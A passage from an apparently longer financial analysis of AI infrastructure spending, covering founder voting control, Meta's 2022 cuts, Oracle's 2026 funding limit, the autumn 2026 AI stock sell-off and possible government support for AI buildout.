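| Microsoft | Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each under 10% | Nothing, but these funds seldom vote against a profitable company's board |

Zuckerberg owns only about 13 percent of Meta but controls it because his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If a founder owns 14 million of a company's 100 million shares and each of his carries ten votes, he has 140 million votes against 86 million for everyone else, or 62 percent. Alphabet has a similar arrangement and also a class of shares with no votes.

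Each Oracle share carries one vote, but many small investors never vote. If Ellison held 38 percent of the shares and holders of 85 percent, including him, voted, he would need only about a tenth of the other votes cast to win.

Voting control therefore protects three of the five companies from a hostile campaign, but a founder who needs outside money still has to satisfy the investors who would buy the company's new shares and bonds.

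### Meta in 2022

Meta's shares reached about $380 in September 2021. In February 2022 they fell 26 percent in a day after the company forecast weak growth, and in July Meta reported its first fall in revenue as a public company. By late October its shares had lost more than 60 percent of their value that year. Shares were falling across the technology sector, but Meta's had dropped 55 percent in 18 months, compared with an average of 19 percent for its large rivals, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*.

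On 24 October Brad Gerstner, the head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Meta. Altimeter owned about 2.5 million shares, or 0.1 percent of the company. Gerstner complained that Meta had too many employees, after its workforce had grown by 32 percent in a year to 83,553, and that it was spending too much on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for a virtual world that people would enter through headsets. He wanted Meta to double its free cash flow to $40 billion a year, and proposed cuts that are listed in BNN Bloomberg (2022). But he urged Meta to keep investing in AI.

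When Meta published its results two days later, it instead planned to raise capital expenditure from about $32 billion in 2022 to between $34 billion and $39 billion in 2023. The next day its shares fell by about 25 percent, to below $100.

Two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts and lowered the top of its spending range to $37 billion. In February 2023 it reduced the range to $30–33 billion, and its shares rose 23 percent in a day. In March it announced another 10,000 job cuts.

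| Gerstner's request | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Employed 23% fewer people at the end of 2023 than in September 2022 |
| Cut capital expenditure to $25 billion | Spent $28 billion in 2023 |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse | Lost $16 billion on its metaverse division in 2023, more than in 2022 |
| Double free cash flow to $40 billion | Reached $43 billion in 2023 |

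Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023. The cuts helped, but so did a recovery in advertising, which lifted revenue by 16 percent.

The restraint lasted about a year. Meta's capital expenditure rose to $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about five times as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. In April 2024 its shares fell by more than 10 percent after it raised its spending plans, but this time it did not reverse them. Revenue was growing by more than 25 percent a year, so Zuckerberg had much less reason to give in to shareholders.

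It is hard to tell how much the letter achieved. Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction* reports that Zuckerberg had told staff a month earlier that Meta would freeze hiring and restructure. Botros writes that the company was reportedly already considering layoffs. Falling revenue and higher interest rates would have encouraged some cuts anyway. Meta also attributed part of the reduction in capital expenditure to a new data centre design that was cheaper and better suited to AI. The 25 percent fall in the share price probably mattered more than the letter, since Meta had ignored Gerstner's request to cut capital expenditure until the price fell.

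Shareholders can therefore influence a founder they can't outvote, at least when his business is also weak. But Zuckerberg chose what to cut, and he protected the project he cared about most. In another downturn that project would probably be AI, which would make AI spending harder to reduce. However, AI now takes up so much of Meta's budget that he could no longer save large sums without cutting it.

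### How investors reacted in 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in developing new models, and OpenAI's chief executive supported him. On Monday morning, investors sold the companies that supply the buildout and bought several of those that pay for it. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports these early moves:

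| Shares on the morning of 14 September | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | down more than 3% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | down 5% to 6% |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% |
| Meta | up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% |
| Alphabet | up almost 2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the income from what they already had. Nvidia would lose orders, but its customers would have more cash. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more free cash flow.

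Other news affected prices that morning. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds touched 5 percent and investors expected another increase in interest rates. All three would normally lower most technology shares, so they explain the chip makers' fall better than the hyperscalers' rise. The split between the two groups is therefore reasonable evidence that some investors would welcome lower spending. But it covers only a few hours of trading, and Luria doubted that any real slowdown was coming.

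On 28 October, three companies gave investors news about their spending on the same day:

| Company | News about spending | Other news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, less than forecast; free cash flow of −$9.1 billion | Revenue and profit below forecasts | down more than 9% in late trading |
| Microsoft | Cash capital expenditure of $39.4 billion, against a forecast of $45.9 billion | Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48%; revenue and profit above forecasts | up almost 3% in late trading |
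| Oracle | Lower capital expenditure in fiscal 2029; at most $20 billion of new financing through May 2030 | Forecast strong free cash flow and confirmed its revenue target | up 13% to 14% at its highest, 10.7% at the close |

Alphabet's shares fell even though its capital expenditure was lower than analysts expected. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that analysts had forecast capital expenditure of $55.1 billion and free cash flow of $2.7 billion. Alphabet spent $3.7 billion less than forecast, but its free cash flow was $11.8 billion worse, so its operations must have brought in about $15.5 billion less cash than analysts had expected. Search revenue also missed forecasts, as 罗 notes. Alphabet repeated that its capital expenditure would exceed $300 billion in 2027, at least 46 percent more than in 2026, but investors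 who already knew about that plan had other reasons to sell.

The rise in Microsoft's shares is just as hard to interpret. The company's capital expenditure was 14 percent below forecast, but faster growth at Azure could have caused it on its own.

Oracle is better evidence because investors reacted to its plans three times in one year. In March its shares rose nearly 10 percent in late trading, although its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $24.7 billion and it planned to spend $50 billion in the fiscal year (Fortune, 2026). Its cloud infrastructure revenue had just grown by 84 percent. In June the shares fell after Oracle announced higher spending than investors expected, even though its results were strong (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors*, 2026). In October they jumped when it promised to stop raising money.

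Investors seem to have become less patient over those months, at least with companies that depend on borrowing, but they still accepted heavy spending from stronger ones. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell in August after its quarterly capital expenditure passed $18 billion, while Amazon's and Microsoft's had risen a few days earlier on good results.

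### Oracle's $20 billion limit

With this promise, Oracle has come closer than any other large AI builder to the capital discipline of the shale companies. It split the $20 billion limit equally between shares and debt. Its free cash flow target for fiscal 2029 surprised analysts, who had expected a negative figure, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*. Oracle (2026) kept its target of at least $225 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030, so it was promising to grow very quickly with little new money from investors.

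Five days after promising to limit its fundraising, Oracle used the whole allowance with a sale of stock and bonds. *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that its shares fell to $119.22 on 2 November, 17.5 percent below their close on the day of the promise. About half of that fall came before Oracle announced the sale. The next morning the shares rose about 6 percent, which *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) attributes to relief that the sale was out of the way.

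Investors bought all of the new bonds, on which Oracle pays between 7 and 8.65 percent interest. The credit spreads were 1.45 to 1.75 percentage points wider than on similar bonds Oracle sold in February, which adds about $162 million a year in interest on $10 billion of debt.

The limit also leaves out several large sources of money:

- Oracle can borrow to replace old debt.
- Suppliers can let it pay later for equipment.
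- Customers can pay in advance or supply their own chips. Oracle valued such arrangements at $75 billion in its results for fiscal 2026.
- Landlords can build data centres for Oracle to rent. It had signed $288 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

Those leases alone are more than 14 times the limit. Oracle has therefore promised shareholders less dilution and bondholders less new debt, but it has not promised to build less before fiscal 2029. Its suppliers, landlords and customers take on much of the financing instead.

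On 20 November, Oracle said it was fully funded for this investment cycle and expected to pay for its own growth from fiscal 2029. If a large customer such as OpenAI paid late before then, Oracle would have to cut spending, find more supplier financing or break its promise. Shareholders could do little about a broken promise except sell, but after the reaction in October, Oracle's managers know how much investors value the promise.

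### Managers with spare cash

Economists have long suspected that managers of rich companies invest too much. Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers prefer to keep spare cash and expand, because a bigger company gives them more power and often more pay. Shareholders would earn more if they received the cash.

Jensen defined "free cash flow" more narrowly than usual, as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. If a company has $10 billion and its good projects need $6 billion, it has $4 billion of free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Its managers might spend that money on projects that return only $3 billion.

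His main example was the oil industry. High oil prices in the 1970s gave oil companies a lot of cash, and they spent it on unrelated businesses and on exploration that cost more than the oil was worth. Jensen cited a study by McConnell and Muscarella, which found that oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, while shares of other industrial companies tended to rise when they announced more investment.

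Jensen thought debt could solve the problem. A manager can cancel a dividend, but a company that misses its interest payments can go bankrupt, so debt forces managers to hand over cash. This works best when the company gives the borrowed money to shareholders. Oracle and Alphabet are borrowing to expand, so their debt allows more investment for now and will restrict them later, when they have to repay it.

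The argument described the hyperscalers better in 2024, when they could pay for almost anything themselves. Two years later, all except Microsoft have to persuade investors to fund part of their plans, which gives investors more influence.

Jensen's theory suggests that companies that raise investment sharply should disappoint their shareholders. Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie tested this in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), using American companies' share returns from 1973 to 1996. They compared each company's investment with its own recent past:

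**abnormal investment = (capex ÷ sales) ÷ (average of that ratio over the previous three years) − 1**

Alphabet's capital expenditure was about 11 percent of revenue in 2023, 15 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025, an average of about 16 percent. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 40 percent. By this measure its abnormal investment is about 1.5, meaning it invests two and a half times its usual share of revenue.

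The companies with the highest abnormal investment later earned roughly 2 percentage points a year less than those with the lowest, after adjusting for size and similar characteristics. Two other results support Jensen. The effect was stronger in companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers had the most freedom, and it disappeared in the late 1980s, when hostile takeovers were common and a wasteful manager could easily lose the company.

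Part of the pattern could arise even if managers wasted no money. When investors accept lower returns, more projects become worthwhile, so companies invest more and low returns follow. This explains less well why the effect disappeared when takeovers were common. A difference of 2 points a year across a large sample is also weak evidence about any single company. It is a mild warning about the hyperscalers and could easily be wrong about one of them.

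### A spending race between two companies

Managers can overspend even if they care only about their shareholders. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, compete for customers who will bring in $200 billion of profit before the cost of data centres. Each can spend either $40 billion or $80 billion on data centres. If they spend the same amount, they split the customers equally. If one spends more, it builds better models and wins 75 percent of the customers.

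| Profit after data centre costs | Birch spends $40 billion | Birch spends $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder spends $40 billion** | Alder $60 billion, Birch $60 billion | Alder $10 billion, Birch $70 billion |
| **Alder spends $80 billion** | Alder $70 billion, Birch $10 billion | Alder $20 billion, Birch $20 billion |

If Birch holds back, Alder earns $70 billion by spending heavily and $60 billion by holding back too. If Birch spends heavily, Alder earns $20 billion by doing the same and $10 billion by holding back. Alder should spend heavily in both cases, and so should Birch. They end up with $20 billion each, although each would have earned $60 billion if both had held back.

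Alder's shareholders can't fix this alone by demanding restraint, because that would cost them $10 billion whatever Birch did. They gain only if Birch holds back too. Luria similarly expected the AI laboratories to either race together or slow down together. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up.

Many investors own both companies through index funds. Together, Alder and Birch earn $120 billion if both hold back and $40 billion if both race, so these investors have a strong reason to want both to hold back. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their capacity, and a fund manager who arranged such an agreement would also take a legal risk. Investors can safely ask every company for more free cash flow, as they did with shale companies, and hope that all of them respond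 at about the same time.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If heavy spending by both companies produced better AI and increased the total profit from $200 billion to $300 billion, each would earn $70 billion by racing, and shareholders should want them to race. People who defend the hyperscalers' budgets believe something like this, and the rapid growth of cloud revenue gives them some support. But if the bigger spender won only 65 percent of the market, it would earn $50 billion by racing alone and would do better to hold back.

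Higher borrowing costs could also end the race without any agreement. In the table, spending heavily costs each company an extra $40 billion and brings in an extra $50 billion before that cost is subtracted. If Alder and Birch each had to borrow the $40 billion on terms that raised its total cost to $60 billion, racing alone would earn $50 billion instead of $70 billion, and racing against each other would earn nothing. Each would then hold back whatever the other did. A small rise in borrowing costs would not be enough, because racing would still earn more than holding back as long as the extra spending cost less than $50 billion.

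## The sell-off of autumn 2026: what fell and what was still being spent

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies faced several of these pressures at once. Shares in Nvidia and the largest neoclouds lost about half their value within weeks, and lenders had already become more selective. The episode is only a partial test of whether AI spending can survive a market downturn, because there was no recession and the companies had made most of their known spending plans before the worst falls.

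### From the October record to December

Nvidia's shares and the Nasdaq Composite both reached record highs on 6 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, puts Nvidia's record value at about $5.7 trillion. In mid-October, data centre and cloud shares slid after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning about AI spending from Gartner, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. By 4 November the Nasdaq was about 7 percent below its record.

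The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies in all industries, fell 4.4 percent, its biggest daily loss since April 2025. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent. Nvidia's rival AMD lost 17.3 percent and CoreWeave 9.8 percent, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost only 2 to 4 percent each.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Nvidia dropped another 14 percent. That brought its loss since 6 October to 47.5 percent, or more than $2.5 trillion, according to Bomey. The Nasdaq had lost 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent.

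| Date | Nasdaq compared with its October record | Nvidia's shares that day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −11.9% | −9.3% |
| 20 November | −17.9% | −14% |
| 1 December | −10.1% | +2.7% |
| 4 December | −12.4% | −7.8% |

AI shares recovered in late November and then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed within 1 percent of its 5 November level, while Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years. The December index figures are calculated from closing levels in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

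By late November, the falls looked much like those of 2000. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, a *Wall Street Journal* column (Mackintosh, 2026), compared seven technology companies that were prominent in both periods. They had fallen by an average of 51 percent from their 2026 highs, compared with 52 percent between their 2000 highs and the end of that year. Oracle fell further this time and Cisco less. The comparison leaves out companies that did not survive the dotcom crash, so it makes 2000 look milder than it was. It also stops at the end of 2000, although the Nasdaq kept falling until October 2002.

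### Spending plans from before the worst falls

The four big hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That was a record, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and 84 percent more than a year earlier. Without finance leases, the total was about $202 billion. But the quarter ended on 30 September, six days before the market's peak, so these figures don't show how the companies responded to the sell-off.

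Their guidance for the year is only slightly more recent. They left it nearly unchanged in late October, at $720–740 billion, but that was before the two worst days for the whole market.

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Meta has to speed up the most, spending between $49 billion and $59 billion to reach its guidance, at least 41 percent more than in the third quarter. If all four reach their targets, that will be weak evidence of resilience, because they will have ordered much of the equipment before October. Their budgets for 2027 will be a better test. Firm figures are probably due early that year, since the companies gave their first figures for 2026 in January 2026.

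In the telecom bust, carriers made more than half of their total spending cut in the second year after share prices peaked. If AI companies followed the same schedule, record spending in 2026 would be normal even at the start of a severe bust.

More recent evidence comes from Nvidia, which by 20 November had reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue outlook for 2027, Bomey notes. Nvidia's sales are its customers' capital expenditure, so large buyers had evidently not made big cuts to their orders in the first six weeks of the sell-off. However, American orders for telecom equipment also kept rising for about three months after the Nasdaq peaked in 2000, then collapsed.

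### What has changed since October

Some news since then concerns where and how the companies build, not how much they spend. On 4 November Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building data centres in the United States would become harder and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Moving a project abroad might delay it, but the company would still spend the money.

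Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 5 November that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects that three neoclouds, Nebius, IREN and Nscale, are building. Microsoft had just lowered its spending plans because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so it has a practical reason to watch its suppliers more closely. The tighter oversight is bad news for the neoclouds' lenders if it means that Microsoft will refuse late capacity.

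*Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts were also trimming their forecasts, while companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years. Both can be true, because a company with a long queue of customers still can't build without a permit or loan. But the companies reporting the queues also need to raise money, so they have a strong interest in making demand sound secure.

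Some companies could still raise new money. Besides the large share sales by Oracle and Anthropic, the trading firm Jane Street agreed on 7 December to invest another $3 billion in CoreWeave's shares. It had already invested $1 billion in April, and Nvidia had invested $2 billion earlier in the year. CoreWeave can still find buyers for its shares, but $3 billion is only about 4 percent of its $72 billion in liabilities.

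### Bloomberg Intelligence's December forecast

In December, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast for neocloud spending in 2027–2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. They lowered their forecasts by 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026).

These are analysts' estimates. The companies themselves have not announced these cuts.

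The neoclouds would spend about $515 billion less in total, or $129 billion less a year. If the percentage cuts for Microsoft and Amazon applied to their 2026 budgets, Microsoft would spend about $19 billion less a year and Amazon about $4 billion less. Most of the expected cuts would therefore be at companies that depend on borrowing.

Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined capital expenditure of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40 percent in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. If growth in 2028 is 8 percent, spending that year would be about 51 percent higher than in 2026. Growth would slow sharply under this forecast, but spending would not collapse as it did in the telecom bust.

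Dan Ives, usually an optimist about technology shares, had reached a similar view on 5 November. He still expected large technology companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought their spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Before the worst falls, the research firm TrendForce had raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50 percent to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

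Bloomberg Intelligence blames expensive borrowing, slow permits and construction delays. Its analyst Mandeep Singh said that demand, early contracts for power and eager lenders had supported rapid expansion until mid-2026, but that almost all of these had since weakened. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) adds that the cuts for Microsoft and Amazon partly reflect the political mood after the November elections.

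Neoclouds do not seem to lack customers. Their revenue is growing at a record rate, and in 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, another neocloud. But Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* that neoclouds are spending far more cash than they earn. This supports Bloomberg Intelligence's explanation that money and construction will limit them more than demand will.

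The analysts started from the weaker credit markets and estimated what would follow, so their forecast is not independent evidence of how companies respond to a downturn. It may also have made conditions slightly worse, since 中财网 reports that neocloud shares fell the day it came out. Analysts raised their forecasts for the hyperscalers by about half in the first seven months of 2026, and they could easily change their minds again if credit improves.

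### Why the shares fell

Worries about returns came first. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October Gartner estimated that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure was at risk of write-downs, which companies make when they accept that an asset is worth less than their accounts show. Gartner's Will Sommer thought that too many companies wanted to supply everything from chips to finished products: "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can’t all be."

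CoreWeave's share price suggests that these worries, together with expensive credit, caused much of the damage to neoclouds. By 5 November its shares had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's peak. They fell about 18% from their election-day price in the two days after the vote, so they must have lost more than a third of their value before investors knew the result.

The elections of 3 November gave investors another reason to sell. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters elected candidates who wanted to restrict data centres and approved ballot measures to restrict them. Some of the measures were moratoriums, which temporarily stop new construction. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that such pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028. Ives expected companies to abandon at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000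 AI data centres they had planned in the United States, and thought up to 20 percent could face much longer waits for approval.

UBS's 30 percent figure for 2028 is the capacity that could be delayed or lost, not a forecast that all of it will be. Builders already have permits for many of the data centres due to open sooner, so the votes should have little effect on compute in 2027.

A moratorium is still a financial problem for a developer with debts. A developer that has borrowed $500 million at 10 percent interest to buy land and power equipment must pay another $50 million for each year it waits. A hyperscaler can wait much more easily, and a moratorium would temporarily increase its free cash flow. That may be why the hyperscalers' shares fell much less than the chip makers' on 5 November.

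Other news that day supports the view that the votes were the main trigger. Fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits, and productivity had grown faster than economists expected. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90 to 4.84 percent, so higher interest rates can't explain the sell-off. The delay is a little puzzling, because the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had risen 3 percent the day before. But technology shares were already falling then, so investors were probably distinguishing between companies that restrictions would hurt and the rest.

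On 20 November Bomey wrote that the "exit" of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the company's future leadership uncertain, but reports from early December still call him chief executive.

The questions about Nvidia's accounts are partly separate. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was examining the company's accounting practices. Two weeks later, Nvidia missed the deadline for a quarterly report for the first time since 2006. It said it had found a material weakness, meaning a flaw in its internal checks that could let a serious error into its accounts.

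Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) gives Nvidia's explanation for the delay: senior managers had failed to set an appropriate tone and had not disclosed relationships that company policy required them to report. Nvidia expected to file within the extension period. Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026) reports that the auditor's earlier approval of Nvidia's internal controls no longer holds.

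None of this shows that Nvidia overstated its sales. But lenders have relied on Nvidia's strength when financing weaker companies. If investors came to distrust Nvidia's accounts, its promises to OpenAI's landlord in Ohio and to CoreWeave would support less borrowing, even if demand for chips stayed strong.

The scandal can't explain the whole sell-off. When Mackintosh made his comparison, Nvidia had fallen 48 percent from its high, but companies with no such scandal had fallen further: Micron by 53 percent, Oracle by 60 percent and Intel by 64 percent. News about revenue also kept hurting AI shares. On 4 December, the day of Nvidia's late-filing notice, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, and the *Straits Times* links that day's fall in other AI shares to this report.

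Each cause would interrupt AI spending in a different way. If investors doubt the returns, they supply less money. If voters stop construction, companies may have money they can't spend. A scandal at one supplier mostly affects the customers and lenders that rely on it, unless investigators find that its reported sales were wrong.

### A sell-off without a recession

The dotcom crash led to a recession, which caused a second deep sell-off in 2001. Nothing similar had happened by early December 2026. American employers had 7.7 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, and manufacturing had expanded for 11 months in a row. The economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, and one weak month does not show that a recession has begun.

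The hyperscalers' older businesses were therefore still growing while the companies' shares fell. In a recession, those businesses could earn less just as outside money became scarce. The autumn of 2026 did not test this, or whether corporate customers would keep buying AI while cutting their other costs.

Interest rates were higher than they would probably be in a recession. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports a ten-year government bond yield of 5.08 percent on 2 December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again the following week. Central banks usually cut rates when the economy shrinks, so AI companies with good credit could then borrow more cheaply than they can now.

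Lower interest rates might do little for the weaker borrowers. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, but telecom carriers kept going bankrupt because lenders doubted they would be repaid. Lenders have the same doubt about a neocloud that pays 16 percent when the government pays 5 percent. If the government's rate fell to 2 percent but lenders became more worried about default, the neocloud's rate might not fall at all.

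A cut in AI spending could also help cause the recession. If the four big hyperscalers increased their 2026 spending by 40 percent in 2027, they would spend about $290 billion more, or nearly 1 percent of American GDP. Some of that would pay for imported chips, so the boost to the American economy would be smaller. If their spending then stopped growing, the boost would disappear, and a large cut would reduce GDP directly. Construction workers and suppliers would lose income, and other companies might respond by advertising less. Alphabet and Meta would then have less advertising revenue to spend on data centres and might have to cut again.

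## Whether governments would fill the gap

If all outside money had stopped in autumn 2026, the four big hyperscalers would have had to cut spending by about $45 billion a quarter, or $180 billion a year. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. To keep AI spending on plan, a government would have to provide roughly $220 billion a year, not including any help for neoclouds or data centre developers.

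Public support so far has been much smaller than private spending. The table compares cases of public support with $730 billion, the midpoint of the four hyperscalers' spending plans for 2026. This comparison overstates public support for AI, because some of the amounts cover several years or also help other industries.

| Kind of support | Example | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
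| Federal loans | Power plants and grid, June to October 2026 | $30.9 billion | 4.2% |
| Government shareholding | Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | 1.2% |
| Tax write-offs | Immediate deduction for equipment, all industries, average yearly cost | about $36 billion | 5% |
| Defence contracts | Four AI laboratories, July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Central bank bond purchases | Federal Reserve, 2020 | about $14 billion | 2% |
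| Gulf state funds | Aligned Data Centers, bought with private partners | $40 billion | 5% |
| Chinese state spending | AI investment in 2025, estimate | about $56 billion | 8% |

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the American government could attract investment in AI computing by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. She called this a "backstop".

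Such a guarantee would be very valuable to a weak borrower. Millbrook Compute's $80 million chip loan costs $28.6 million a year at 16 percent interest. If the government promised to repay the lender, Millbrook might pay 6 percent, or $23.1 million a year, and could then survive a 20 percent fall in rent. The government would pay nothing unless borrowers defaulted, but defaults could be expensive. If it guaranteed $200 billion of loans, a fifth defaulted and lenders recovered half of what they were owed, it would lose $20 billion.

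Friar retracted the remark the same night. The next morning David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout because "if one fails, others will take its place" (The Blaze). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also rejected guarantees for the company's data centres. He suggested that governments instead build a reserve of computing power for their own use (PC Gamer). Officials then said that they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

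Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House for other help. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) describes a filing that sought to extend a tax credit for chip factories, worth 35 percent of the investment, to AI servers and data centres. If $500 billion a year of American data centre spending qualified, the credit would be worth $175 billion a year, almost as much as the hyperscalers would lose if outside money stopped. The tax request could therefore cost far more than the guarantees that caused the uproar.

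In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House for assurances that it would not prop up AI companies. The White House had not replied by late January 2026, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from the senator's office. The administration had publicly ruled out a bailout, but nothing binds it to that position.

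### Loans, tax breaks and contracts

The Energy Department already has about $250 billion available to lend, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects*. That is about a third of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for one year. In June 2026 the department announced $17.5 billion in loans for ten large nuclear reactors, which ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) links to demand from data centres. In July it lent up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). Another $10.1 billion for the power companies Constellation and Alliant followed in October (Walton, 2026, *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*).

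These loans ease the power shortage but don't pay for chips. The new reactors will also take years to build, so they can't help a company that runs short of money in 2027.

Tax write-offs help sooner. Since January 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income immediately. At a tax rate of 21 percent, a company that buys $100 million of chips saves $21 million in the first year. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would save $4.2 million that year and the rest later. Getting the other $16.8 million early is worth only about $2 million at an interest rate of 6 percent a year.

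The write-off currently does little for OpenAI, because a company needs taxable profits to benefit from it immediately. It also can't fill a new funding gap at the hyperscalers, because their reported cash flow already includes the tax savings.

Government contracts are smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. The four hyperscalers spend that much in less than ten hours. Research contracts are similar in size, such as the Energy Department's partnership with AMD for two supercomputers, which is worth about $1 billion, including private money. The American defence budget is about $1 trillion a year, so even a very large increase in military spending on AI would replace only part of the private money.

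### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the American government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Intel announced that the money would come from grants it had already won but not yet received. The deal therefore gave Intel the money sooner and with fewer conditions, but did not increase the amount the government had promised.

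Intel's board had little room to refuse the government's proposal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to treat the proposal as a negotiation. A shareholder is suing over the deal, and a hearing is due on 10 December 2026. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms.

The value of the government's stake in Intel fell from about $61 billion in June 2026 to about $24 billion on 6 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*). The investment was still very profitable on paper. But a government that had bought AI shares in June to support the industry would have lost more than half its money by November, which would have made a second purchase hard to defend.

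Intel's is the largest of many such deals. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a count of 49 government investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. The investments cover minerals, energy and other industries as well as chips. Washington also takes money out of AI. It let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds.

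Some proposals would extend public ownership to the laboratories. In June 2026 Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in companies such as OpenAI, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, though no legal mechanism existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A month later Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At OpenAI's November valuation, 5 percent would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI would receive no cash for the donated shares, but it would gain a powerful shareholder with a reason to keep it in business.

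### Gulf and Chinese state money

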